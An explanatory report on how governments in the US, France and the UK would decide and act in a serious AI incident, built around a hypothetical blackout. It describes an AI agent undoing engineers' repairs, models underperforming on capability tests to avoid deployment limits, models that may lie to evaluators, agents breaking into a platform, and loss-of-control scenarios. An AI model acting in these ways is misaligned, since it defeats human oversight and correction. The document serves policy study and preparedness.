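# Who decides in a serious AI incident: heads of state, heads of government and emergency command bodies

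## Serious AI incidents and the decisions they put to a government

A serious AI incident is one in which an artificial intelligence system causes, or credibly threatens to cause, harm on a scale that calls for a national government response. The harm might be a blackout, a frozen payment system or a breach of military secrets. Governments would respond largely through the arrangements they built for floods, epidemics, terrorist attacks and computer failures. Under those arrangements, some decisions fall to a president or prime minister, others to a ministry, and others to a committee that meets only in a crisis. This division affects how fast a government can act and whom the public can hold to account.

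General-purpose AI models cause the most concern. Trained on very large amounts of data, these models can write, program and analyse across many subjects. With access to tools such as a web browser or a firm's control software, they can also carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Engineers call such a system an agent.

### What counts as a serious AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a deliberately broad definition of an AI incident. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the term covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could cause such harm but has not yet done so is an AI hazard.

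Most AI incidents in this sense never reach a minister. If a chatbot copies a novelist's work, a court can deal with it. An incident becomes serious for a national government when the harm it causes or threatens is large. The UK Government's *Amber Book* (2025), the British manual for crisis management, defines an emergency as an event or situation that causes or may cause serious damage to human welfare, to the environment, or to the country's security as a result of war or terrorism. Officials can therefore treat something as an emergency before anyone is harmed. An AI system acting on its own doesn't fit well under war or terrorism, so a British government would probably have to cite damage to human welfare to call the incident an emergency.

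Ordinary software can also cause a national crisis. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. But the cause was a fixed piece of code, which engineers could find and withdraw. The behaviour of an AI model comes out of its training, and there may be no faulty line to remove. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain, developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit. (Their report is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations.)

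The line between an AI incident and a cyberattack by people is harder to draw. In a cyberattack, people choose the target and direct the steps, even if they use AI tools, as some criminals and state-linked groups already do. In the clearest kind of AI incident, the system selects the steps and nobody asked for the harm. Many cases would fall in between. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested the US government's readiness for three threats: a powerful system that escapes human control, a foreign theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and users who get round a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. People are responsible for the second and third threats, so police and diplomats can put pressure on the person or state involved. Responding to a model that causes harm on its own requires cutting off its access to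 computers.

Loss of control is a narrower and more extreme idea than a serious AI incident. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control, with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that blacks out a city has caused a serious AI incident, but if an engineer can stop it by revoking its password, nobody has lost control in this sense. Bengio and colleagues think loss of control would require a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives it the access to do so. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, they judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to bring this about. They report that experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are plausible.

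Other writers use a lower threshold for loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, applies the term where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, uses three bands of severity, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises. "Deviation" covers harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded loss of control" means severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict loss of control" is permanent. A ministry using Apollo's scale could therefore report a loss of control that another ministry, using the international report's definition, would record as a malfunction. This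 difference matters if the label decides whether officials alert the prime minister.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concludes from the phrase "extremely costly or impossible" that response plans are useful only when control can still be regained. Otherwise, only precautions taken beforehand could have helped. Gruetzemacher calls some of the recoverable cases adversarial, meaning that a system intentionally works against human control, and others accidental, as when several automated systems interact faster than people can supervise them. Officials may not know which kind they are facing in the first hours of an incident.

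### The decisions, in order

Suppose an electricity network operator uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand. Substations begin to disconnect, and the agent keeps undoing the engineers' attempts to reconnect them. A company in a second country trained the model, and the servers running it are in a third. The government of the country losing electricity faces eight decisions, roughly in this order.

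1. Is it real? A blackout has many possible causes, and early reports will probably describe an equipment fault or an intruder. Gruetzemacher treats detection and verification as separate steps, and the second may be the harder. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, the system mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, and its evaluators do not believe they could tell if it was lying. Ministers may have to act on a report that nobody has confirmed.

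2. Who leads? The energy ministry knows the substations, the technology ministry knows the AI companies, and the security services know about intruders. Until someone settles the matter, each may wait for the others or issue its own instructions to the network operator.

3. Is it an emergency? The answer may be an internal judgement that gets officials out of bed. It may also be an emergency declaration, a formal act that makes powers available which the government does not hold in normal times. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

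4. What must the company disclose? Investigators will want the agent's logs, the instructions the operator gave it, and a list of other customers who run the same model. A company worried about lawsuits or trade secrets may hand over less than they need, and without a law behind it the government is only asking a favour.

5. Should a system stop, or a network be cut off from others? A stop order is a binding government order to halt, restrict or isolate an AI system or the computers that run it. Halting this one agent might leave the grid with nothing to balance it. Halting every copy of the model would also take it away from hospitals and banks that have had no trouble with it.

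6. What should the public hear? People need to know how long the power will be off and what to do in the meantime. Whether to blame an AI system is a different matter, since an early statement could turn out to be wrong and would be difficult to take back.

7. Which foreign governments need a call? Two obvious candidates are the country where the company has its headquarters and the country where the servers stand. Any other country whose grid relies on the same model has an interest too, and may have only hours to act on the warning.

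8. When do the measures end? Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat simply restores the earlier conditions. Leaving the measures in place has costs as well, in lost services and in powers that outlive their reason. A sunset clause deals with part of this problem, by ending an emergency power or order on a set date unless someone renews it.

In a real incident, these decisions would come out of order. A minister might face the fifth before anyone has settled the second, and evidence in the company's logs could lead officials to revisit the first.

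### Legal power, coordination and operational command

These decisions call for different kinds of authority, and whoever chairs the crisis meeting may not have all of them. If a chemical warehouse beside a railway catches fire, for example, a senior fire officer tells the crews where to go and when to pull back. This is operational command, the direction of the people and systems that carry out a response. In the capital, a committee provides coordination by getting the transport, health and environment departments to agree on a single plan, although its chair cannot order any of them to follow it. The transport minister then uses a legal power to close the line, signing an order that the train company must obey.

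In the warehouse fire, all three belong to public authorities in one country, but in the blackout they are spread more widely. Technicians at a foreign data centre may be the only people who can shut the agent down. A crisis committee can bring the ministries together and question the company, but it may have no right to instruct anyone. If the law allows, the energy minister can order the network operator to disconnect the agent, but cannot order the data centre abroad to switch it off. A prime minister's decision to stop the agent would therefore still need a minister's signature and a technician's cooperation.

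A government may also lack one of the three altogether. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI. That is a campaigning organisation's reading of the law, and no court has tested it. If it is right, British ministers could still depend on a company's consent, however well they coordinated.

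Three actors appear in almost every country's emergency arrangements. The leader is the head of state or head of government who actually holds the power to decide. A head of state, such as a monarch or president, may have real powers or only formal ones, while a head of government directs the executive; the US president is both. An emergency command body is a committee, headquarters or task force that runs the response to a crisis, whether or not it can give orders. Britain's is COBR, short for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The lead department is the ministry responsible for a given kind of emergency and answerable for the response, such as the British Treasury when something disrupts critical financial services.

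### Why existing arrangements fit badly

Much of what makes the blackout difficult would be familiar to people who have handled a cyberattack or a pandemic, most obviously the uncertainty about its cause. The UK Government gives a novel virus with unknown transmission dynamics and health impacts as an example of a complex emergency, and investigators of a cyberattack often start without knowing who is inside the network. AI adds the complication that a model may behave differently when examined, as a human intruder might but a virus would not. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment.

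The two comparisons differ in speed. British planners distinguish a "rising tide" crisis, with a lead time of days, weeks or even months, from a "rapid onset" one that leaves little time to consider options. Their examples include a disease outbreak abroad for the first and a cyberattack on the health and care system for the second. Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. A fault in a widely used model might spread within minutes or hours, before a committee had met. An AI incident could also develop slowly. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the developer's own tests show danger signs before the emergency. *Signals in the Noise* discusses the view that people can lose control gradually, through drift and dependence on AI systems, with no single event to respond to.

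Other emergencies offer a weaker parallel for the company's position. In a pandemic, doctors and public laboratories can examine patients and samples directly. The victim of a cyberattack holds much of the evidence, but usually wants to remove the attacker as much as the government does. An AI developer may hold the model, the logs and the expertise, and may also be blamed for the incident. Somani and colleagues point out that detection currently depends on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited checking by independent evaluators. If anyone can download and modify a model, there may be no company monitoring how people use it.

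A government cannot lawfully switch off a data centre in another country by issuing an order at home. Foreign servers have long caused this problem in cyberattacks. Pandemics also cross borders, but a government can treat patients on its own territory without asking anyone's permission. Gruetzemacher sees coordination between governments or a violation of sovereignty as the only possibilities for an AI system that has spread across several states.

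It is clearer who leads the response to a cyberattack or a pandemic than to an AI incident. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) assigns natural outbreaks of infectious human disease in England to the health department from start to finish. For cyberattacks, the National Cyber Security Centre leads the country's defence and grades incidents by severity. It put 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review in the top three categories, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The department responsible for each affected sector handles the wider disruption from a cyberattack or major software failure: the Treasury for finance, the energy department for electricity, and the technology department for telecommunications. If one AI model failed in banks and power stations at the same time,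 two departments would lead under that rule, and neither would be the department that deals with AI companies.

Wasil and colleagues raised the same worry about the United States in 2024 and urged the federal government to clarify which agencies would be responsible for AI emergencies that cut across departments. In February 2026 a British parliamentarian asked what mechanisms the government uses to coordinate preparedness for a loss of control over AI across departments. The minister's written answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research at the government's AI Security Institute and a consortium distributing up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended. It did not name a lead department or a mechanism for responding to an incident.

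A plan may still exist, since the government leaves a few risks off its published list for national security reasons. If there is no plan, the general British rule for unclear cases would apply. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, would coordinate the response and lead where necessary while advising on which ministry should take over. That is a sensible stopgap in a slow crisis, but in a fast one officials could still be choosing the lead department when they need it to act.

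## What heads of state and heads of government can do in an emergency

When officials cannot agree which department should lead, they take the question to the president or prime minister, who can settle it in one meeting. The constitution determines whether that person can then sign an order that binds a company. The American president is both head of state and head of government, while the French president shares executive power with a prime minister. The British king acts on the advice of ministers, so the prime minister and cabinet decide.

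The person who signs an order may not be the person who decided on it. On 16 March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron announced France's first covid lockdown on television, but his prime minister, Édouard Philippe, signed the decree that gave it legal force. Macron had the effective power to impose the lockdown, while Philippe had the formal power. The holders of these two powers usually act together, and people notice the division only when one of them is unavailable or refuses.

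### The United States

An emergency does not in itself give an American president the right to take over a business. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to stop a strike from interrupting supplies for the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because no law authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to take over a data centre would also need a law that authorised it.

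The usual starting point is the U.S. Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976). The president declares a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president can declare one on their own judgement. But the declaration only gives access to powers in other laws, and the president must specify which ones, in the declaration or a separate executive order, before using them. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a joint resolution, which the president may veto. In *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a guide for congressional staff, Greene counted 16 such resolutions, one of which had become law.

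In an AI incident, the hard step is naming a law to act under. The strongest candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents mostly use for sanctions. It allows the president to block, compel or prohibit the use or transfer of any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. That could plausibly cover an order to American companies to stop running a foreign developer's model. However, the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" (50 U.S.C. § 1701).

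A president could easily meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat if a foreign company had trained the agent that caused a blackout and the agent ran on foreign servers. An incident caused by a model that a Californian company trained and ran in Virginia would probably not qualify. Government lawyers might find a foreign interest in the property, such as an overseas shareholder, but they would still have to show a foreign threat. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with models from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. An order to OpenAI that July would have had a weak legal basis under IEEPA, because the danger came from inside the United States.

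The courts have also become less willing to stretch the law. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held on 20 February that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Donald Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", but the majority found no power to tax in them. Three of the six justices in the majority would also require clear permission from Congress before a president uses an emergency law for something of vast economic importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so the stricter rule did not win a majority. The ruling does little to protect a foreign AI system, since IEEPA does list the power to prohibit the "use" of property. But it makes a creative reading of the foreign-threat condition riskier. The Court's summary describes the threat as originating "primarily" abroad, which is narrower than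 the statute's phrase, and the difference could matter for an American model running on servers in several countries.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 requires neither a foreign threat nor a declared emergency. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, explains that the president can make companies fill certain orders before all others, pay to expand production, and approve agreements between competitors that would normally break antitrust law. The Act also lets the government demand information. In an AI incident, the government might use the Act to send a developer's engineers to the network operator before other customers, or to let rival laboratories compare what they know about a fault. The Act is mainly meant to get companies to supply things, so it is an odd tool for making a company stop doing something.

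President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act's information power in a 2023 order that made AI developers report on their models. Mehra argues that he exceeded the Act, because the order dealt with speculative harms and had little connection to producing goods for defence. Her objection would be weaker during a blackout, because she accepts that the Act covers the protection of critical infrastructure and national responses to accidents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 24 February 2026 his Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned the AI company Anthropic that he would invoke the Act unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought that the outcome would depend on what the government demanded. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had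 apparently dropped the threat and chosen to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. The dispute did not settle how far the government can use the Act against an unwilling AI developer.

Agreements between competitors may take too long to arrange during an incident. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, Trump authorized Hegseth in June 2026 to use such agreements for munitions. The official in charge had been working on one since around September.

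Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch, but its emergency powers are broader for radio than for wire communications. The U.S. Code lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or any "other national emergency". To close wire communication facilities, which Congress added to the section in 1942, the president must proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States. A domestic AI emergency might therefore justify shutting down a mobile phone mast but not the fibre-optic cable into a data centre. Even in wartime, a company that defied the order would usually face a fine of no more than $5,000. Franklin Roosevelt used the section for radio three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, though JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls it "rarely (if ever) invoked".

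### France

Article 16 of the French constitution gives the president the broadest emergency power in the three countries. He can use it only when the institutions of the Republic, the independence of the nation, its territory or its international commitments are under serious and immediate threat, and the regular functioning of the constitutional authorities has broken down. He must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council, which rules on constitutional questions, but he does not need the prime minister's signature. He then addresses the nation and takes whatever measures the circumstances demand. After 30 days, the head of either house, or 60 members of one, can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold. After 60 days, the Council examines this without being asked.

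Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, after a group of generals seized Algiers, and kept it in force until the end of September, although the revolt collapsed within days. Few AI incidents would meet its conditions, which include an interruption in the normal functioning of the constitutional authorities. Even a blackout across half of France would not qualify if ministers could still meet and parliament could still vote. Article 16 might apply if the same incident also disabled the government's communications.

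A lesser measure is the state of emergency, under a 1955 law. The Council of Ministers, which the president chairs, declares it by decree for up to 12 days, and only parliament can extend it. One of the grounds for declaring it is an event serious enough to amount to a public calamity, which could include a long blackout, whatever its cause. The powers include curfews, house searches and restrictions on movement. Parliament designed them to control people, and they would do little to stop software.

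In practice, a French response to an AI incident would depend more on the prime minister, who directs the government's work and can activate an interministerial crisis unit. French courts also recognise a power to take exceptional measures in exceptional circumstances, even where no statute provides for them. In May 2024, Prime Minister Gabriel Attal blocked the social network TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during deadly riots. The block lasted two weeks. In April 2025 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled it unlawful because Attal had set no end date and had not looked for alternatives. The court accepted, however, that a prime minister may interrupt such a service if events are grave enough, no milder measure is immediately available and the interruption lasts only as long as it takes to find one.

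The case concerned a social network, so applying it to an AI service is a guess, though a reasonable one. The case fits a domestic incident better than anything in the American statutes does, because the origin of the danger does not matter. A prime minister who blocked a model for 48 hours while engineers looked for a way to isolate one faulty agent would have a decent argument. The argument would be weaker if the block also cut off hospitals that were using the model without trouble.

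### The United Kingdom

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the main general emergency law in Britain. It allows the government to make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Normally this is done by Order in Council. Ministers put a text to the king, who approves it at a meeting of the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians whose part is a formality. If arranging this would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make the regulations alone. The Act gives that right to the prime minister, any secretary of state and the commissioners of the Treasury, most of whom are in practice government whips.

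Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The regulations must be urgently needed to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak. The regulations begin with a statement in which their maker describes the emergency and declares that the measures are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights law. Ministers lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can then make new ones.

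On paper, the Act suits an AI incident very well. It defines damage to human welfare partly through a list of effects, including disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, to communications, to transport and to health services. The cause can be a storm or an AI model, and the model need not be British. Threatened damage also counts, so ministers need not wait for disruption to begin. Given these provisions, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's complaint that the government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis looks too strong.

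The complaint is stronger when applied to the first few hours. Unless officials had a draft ready, lawyers would have to write the regulations during the incident, and a minister would have to be satisfied of the facts while engineers still disagreed about them. The regulations would not apply to servers abroad, and they could not impose more than three months in prison on the managers of a company that disobeyed. British governments have also been reluctant to use Part 2. During the covid pandemic they relied instead on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed that Act in a few days, but an AI incident might not allow that much time.

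### What only a leader can readily do

Ministers can hold most legal powers in an emergency, and they already hold many of them. A few tasks, however, are hard for a head of state or head of government to delegate.

One power is command of the armed forces. If a harmful AI system is running on servers abroad and the government there refuses to help, the remaining options include a cyber operation and even a physical strike. The American and French presidents command their armed forces under their constitutions. In Britain the king is commander-in-chief in name, and the prime minister decides with the cabinet. Using soldiers at home needs less authority. A British defence minister can approve a request for army generators and drivers. American troops can help with relief, but federal law generally bars them from police work unless Congress has authorised it.

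Leaders also settle disputes between ministers. For example, the energy secretary may want an AI service cut off while the health secretary wants it kept running for hospitals, and each may be right about their own sector. A British prime minister has few statutory powers to impose an answer, because most Acts give powers to "the Secretary of State". But those words normally cover any secretary of state, and the prime minister appoints and dismisses all of them. If one refuses to sign, the prime minister can dismiss them within the hour and a colleague can sign instead. An American president can also dismiss a cabinet secretary, but replacing one raises more questions about who may lawfully act. In France, the prime minister usually settles such disputes, and the president does so when the issue is important enough.

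The third task is speaking to a foreign counterpart. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a separate communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which nearly match. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November".

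The leaders' remarks were further apart. Trump wrote before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In these remarks, neither leader explained when anyone would use the channel. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had not given a starting date, listed the incidents that would justify a call or said what information the two sides would share.

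By mid-November the details were still missing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the governments were establishing a direct channel so that each could promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel on 12 November as under development. Seven weeks is not long for an agreement of this kind, but warnings about an incident that month might still have had to go through embassies and ordinary diplomatic calls.

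A channel for incidents could connect technical staff instead of the two leaders. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such staff would probably have to run it. He suggested that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for a warning. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents, and then a shared threshold for warning each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command-and-control systems or infrastructure of similar importance. This division seems sensible, because an engineer can send the technical details of a runaway agent, but only Trump could credibly assure Xi that the United States had not launched an attack and would not exploit the confusion.

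A channel between two governments helps only if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. Triolo expects an AI channel to remain useful in tense periods if the two governments can agree on how to protect sensitive information. But the balloon episode suggests that political anger could close the channel during an unexplained incident, when it would be needed most.

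### When the leader cannot be reached

Legal rules for replacing a leader are better suited to death or grave illness than to an hour out of contact. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US constitution, the vice-president takes over if he and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president cannot do the job. In France, the government can ask the Constitutional Council to find the president incapable, and if the Council does so, the head of the Senate steps in. Britain has no fixed rule of succession for a prime minister. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care in April 2020, Dominic Raab deputised because Johnson had asked him to.

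A leader's emergency powers are of little use if nobody can reach the leader. On the morning of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush was visiting a school in Florida and then aboard an aircraft with unreliable communications. Vice-President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, passed on permission to shoot down hijacked airliners some time after 10:10. The last of the four had already crashed at 10:03. Both men said that Bush had given the authority in an earlier call, but the official commission on the attacks found no documentary evidence of that call.

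South Korea had a worse case on 16 April 2014, when the ferry Sewol sank and 304 people died, most of them schoolchildren. Prosecutors later found that the head of the National Security Office had phoned President Park Geun-hye and got no answer. An aide went to her residence and called her out of her bedroom at about 10:20. The last known message from a passenger went out at 10:17. Rescuers did not need Park's permission to begin, and her absence doesn't explain the coastguard's failures, but nobody could have signed for her if her signature had been required.

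British emergency law handles this problem best, because any secretary of state can make the regulations. The French prime minister can sign most urgent orders without the president. Some American powers still depend on the president. A standing order delegates most of section 706 to the director of the White House science office, for example, but the director can act only after the president has issued the necessary proclamation. In an AI incident, the failure that causes the emergency could also make a leader unreachable, for example by disrupting networks in a country the leader is visiting.

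A lawful successor may also be overloaded. After South Korea's parliament impeached the president and then the prime minister standing in for him, Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok became acting president on 27 December 2024. Two days later an airliner crashed at Muan, killing 179 people. Because the interior minister had resigned, Choi ran the disaster headquarters himself while also holding the duties of president, prime minister and finance minister.

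### When a president and prime minister disagree

France has had three periods of cohabitation, in which the president faces a hostile majority in parliament and has to appoint a prime minister from that majority. The last ended in 2002. The constitution is ambiguous about who controls defence. The president is head of the armed forces, but the government has them at its disposal and the prime minister is responsible for national defence.

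The hardest test came in the spring of 1988, when separatists in New Caledonia held a group of gendarmes hostage in a cave on the island of Ouvéa. President François Mitterrand and Prime Minister Jacques Chirac were running against each other for the presidency, with the final vote on 8 May. Chirac's government wanted an assault, and Mitterrand, as head of the armed forces, consented. Troops attacked on 5 May and freed the hostages; 19 separatists and two soldiers died. Even bitter rivals were able to reach a decision, but they had about two weeks and a situation that both could understand.

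In an AI incident under cohabitation, the prime minister could probably block a service by decree without asking the president. The president could refuse to sign a decree declaring a state of emergency, and could hold back the armed forces. Article 16 would let him act without the prime minister's agreement, but only after a breakdown of the constitutional authorities, and a dispute over whether to switch off an AI model would not qualify. Foreign governments might hear two French positions. Mitterrand and Chirac both attended the 1986 Tokyo summit of leading economies, each determined to speak for France. The system can survive a disagreement lasting days, but if an agent were disconnecting substations by the minute, the prime minister's decree would probably settle the matter before the president had time to object.

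South Korea has had the opposite problem, with offices denying that they were in charge. A week after the Sewol sank, the presidential office said that the "control tower" for disasters, the Korean phrase for the body that directs a response, was the central disaster headquarters under the interior ministry and not its own National Security Office. Several ministries had opened their own headquarters, and early reports wrongly claimed that nearly everyone on board was safe. Parliament later changed the law so that the prime minister could take over the central headquarters when an emergency required the whole government. In 2017 the next administration disclosed that Park's officials had altered the national crisis guidelines by hand after the sinking to remove the reference to the National Security Office as control tower.

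The argument continued after the new law passed. After a crowd crush in the Itaewon district of Seoul killed 159 people in October 2022, the president's chief of staff told parliament that the situation room in the presidential office was a staff unit, not the country's disaster control tower.

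## Cabinet crisis committees: the British model and its variants

When a crisis grows too large for one ministry, Britain coordinates its response through a committee called COBR. Ministers meet there, agree on a response and return to their departments to carry it out. The UK Government sets out these arrangements in the Amber Book, which the Cabinet Office rewrote in April 2025. The book is guidance and no statute creates COBR, so officials can depart from the text when it doesn't suit a crisis.

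### When a crisis reaches COBR

Police, fire crews, councils and hospitals handle most British emergencies themselves, and central government may only send a liaison officer. A lead department takes charge nationally when local services need its help to cope, typically because the emergency has hit one sector badly or several mildly. Ministers use COBR when the effects are nationwide, when damage spreads from one sector to others, or when the lead department can no longer coordinate everyone involved. They are also more likely to meet if the event is rare and planners did not foresee it, or if Parliament and the press are intensely interested.

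None of these thresholds is numerical. Officials could therefore decide that an AI incident passes the test for novelty while the damage is still small. The Amber Book advises officials who are in doubt to activate COBR and stand it down later if necessary, although it contains no presumption in favour of activation.

The prime minister's office decides whether to hold a meeting, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The department often asks for help, but the Cabinet Office can also recommend a meeting on its own assessment. This is useful if a department has underestimated a problem, or if no department thinks it is responsible.

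### Who does what

The prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the secretary of state of the lead department usually chairs COBR. The chair is supposed to set departmental interests aside, which is easier for a prime minister than for an energy secretary whose own officials approved the failing system. COBR has no fixed membership, so the chair decides who attends. Senior officials normally meet first to resolve what they can and prepare the remaining decisions for ministers.

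A Lead Minister directs the response, settles disputes between departments and normally chairs COBR. The prime minister can take this role or give it to a colleague. The Crisis Senior Responsible Owner, the civil servant in overall charge of coordination, advises the Lead Minister and can take interim decisions between ministerial meetings. The lead department remains in place throughout, supplying most of the expertise and dealing with the cause of the crisis and the main damage.

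Accountability is less clear. Under the Amber Book, the Lead Minister answers to Parliament for central government's collective response, but so does the lead department, through its own secretary of state. If the prime minister led the response to a blackout, MPs could ask both the prime minister and the energy secretary the same question, and each could reasonably refer them to the other.

### Why a COBR decision still needs a signature

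A ministerial meeting of COBR is a cabinet committee, so the convention of collective responsibility applies. Ministers may argue during the meeting, but the agreed decision binds every member of the government, including those who did not attend. A minister who cannot accept it is expected to resign. A small group can therefore commit the whole government without waiting for the full cabinet to meet.

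A COBR decision does not bind anyone outside the government, because COBR has no legal powers of its own. The energy secretary would still have to sign any order to an electricity company. Under the Carltona principle, civil servants can often sign in a minister's name, which helps when an order is needed overnight. But they cannot make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, because those need a senior minister.

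The minister also cannot treat COBR's conclusion as an instruction. In 1970 the High Court quashed a housing minister's refusal to allow gravel extraction on farmland because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A minister may give great weight to what colleagues want, but has to consider the case personally. In a fast-moving AI incident, the minister might do this by questioning a lawyer and an engineer for ten minutes and keeping a written note of their answers.

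The work is divided further when the government considers emergency regulations. According to the UK Government's appendices to the Amber Book, the prime minister and other senior ministers would normally decide whether existing law was adequate. The lead department then drafts the regulations and chairs the working group on their content, while COBR agrees the wording. If ministers had not yet chosen a lead department, the Cabinet Office would presumably have to find people to draft the regulations.

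### Which department leads on AI

Until July 2026 the obvious candidate was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran AI policy and housed the AI Security Institute. Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department that month. AI policy and dealings with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, who in March had answered the parliamentary question about loss of control, is now AI minister there, according to Privacy Laws & Business's *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. He also attends cabinet, Penketh notes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, a briefing for BCS, the professional body for computing.

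The Cabinet Office therefore leads on AI policy. The department responsible for policy on a risk is usually the lead department in an emergency, so the Cabinet Office would probably lead in an AI emergency. This is an inference from the general rule, and a formal designation would be safer. Ministers could make one when they publish new expectations for lead departments, which they have promised for autumn 2026.

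The move usefully puts the people who know about AI in the same department as the people who would call a COBR meeting. The Cabinet Office runs COBR and keeps a round-the-clock watch for emerging incidents. But it is also supposed to act as a broker in COBR, testing each department's proposals and resolving disputes. If the energy department wanted a model shut down and the AI minister's officials disagreed, the Cabinet Office would have to resolve a dispute in which it was also a party.

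The government also created a UK AI Taskforce in July, inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. MLex describes its purpose as unlocking opportunities for growth, which does not suggest an emergency command role.

The old technology department's other functions have been divided, with digital policy going to an enlarged culture department and science going to the business department, along with the unit that screens takeovers for security risks. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) presents this as a way to put technology where it can do most for growth. An AI incident could involve all three departments. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes a year and that "12 months is an eternity in AI", as Computer Weekly reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

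### The blackout in COBR

A blackout caused by an AI agent would at first look like an ordinary power cut. Local services would check on people in lifts and care homes, and the energy department would lead the national response. If engineers then traced the fault to the agent, and two banks using the same model reported strange payments, the Treasury would become involved too. At that point the Cabinet Office would almost certainly advise the prime minister to convene COBR.

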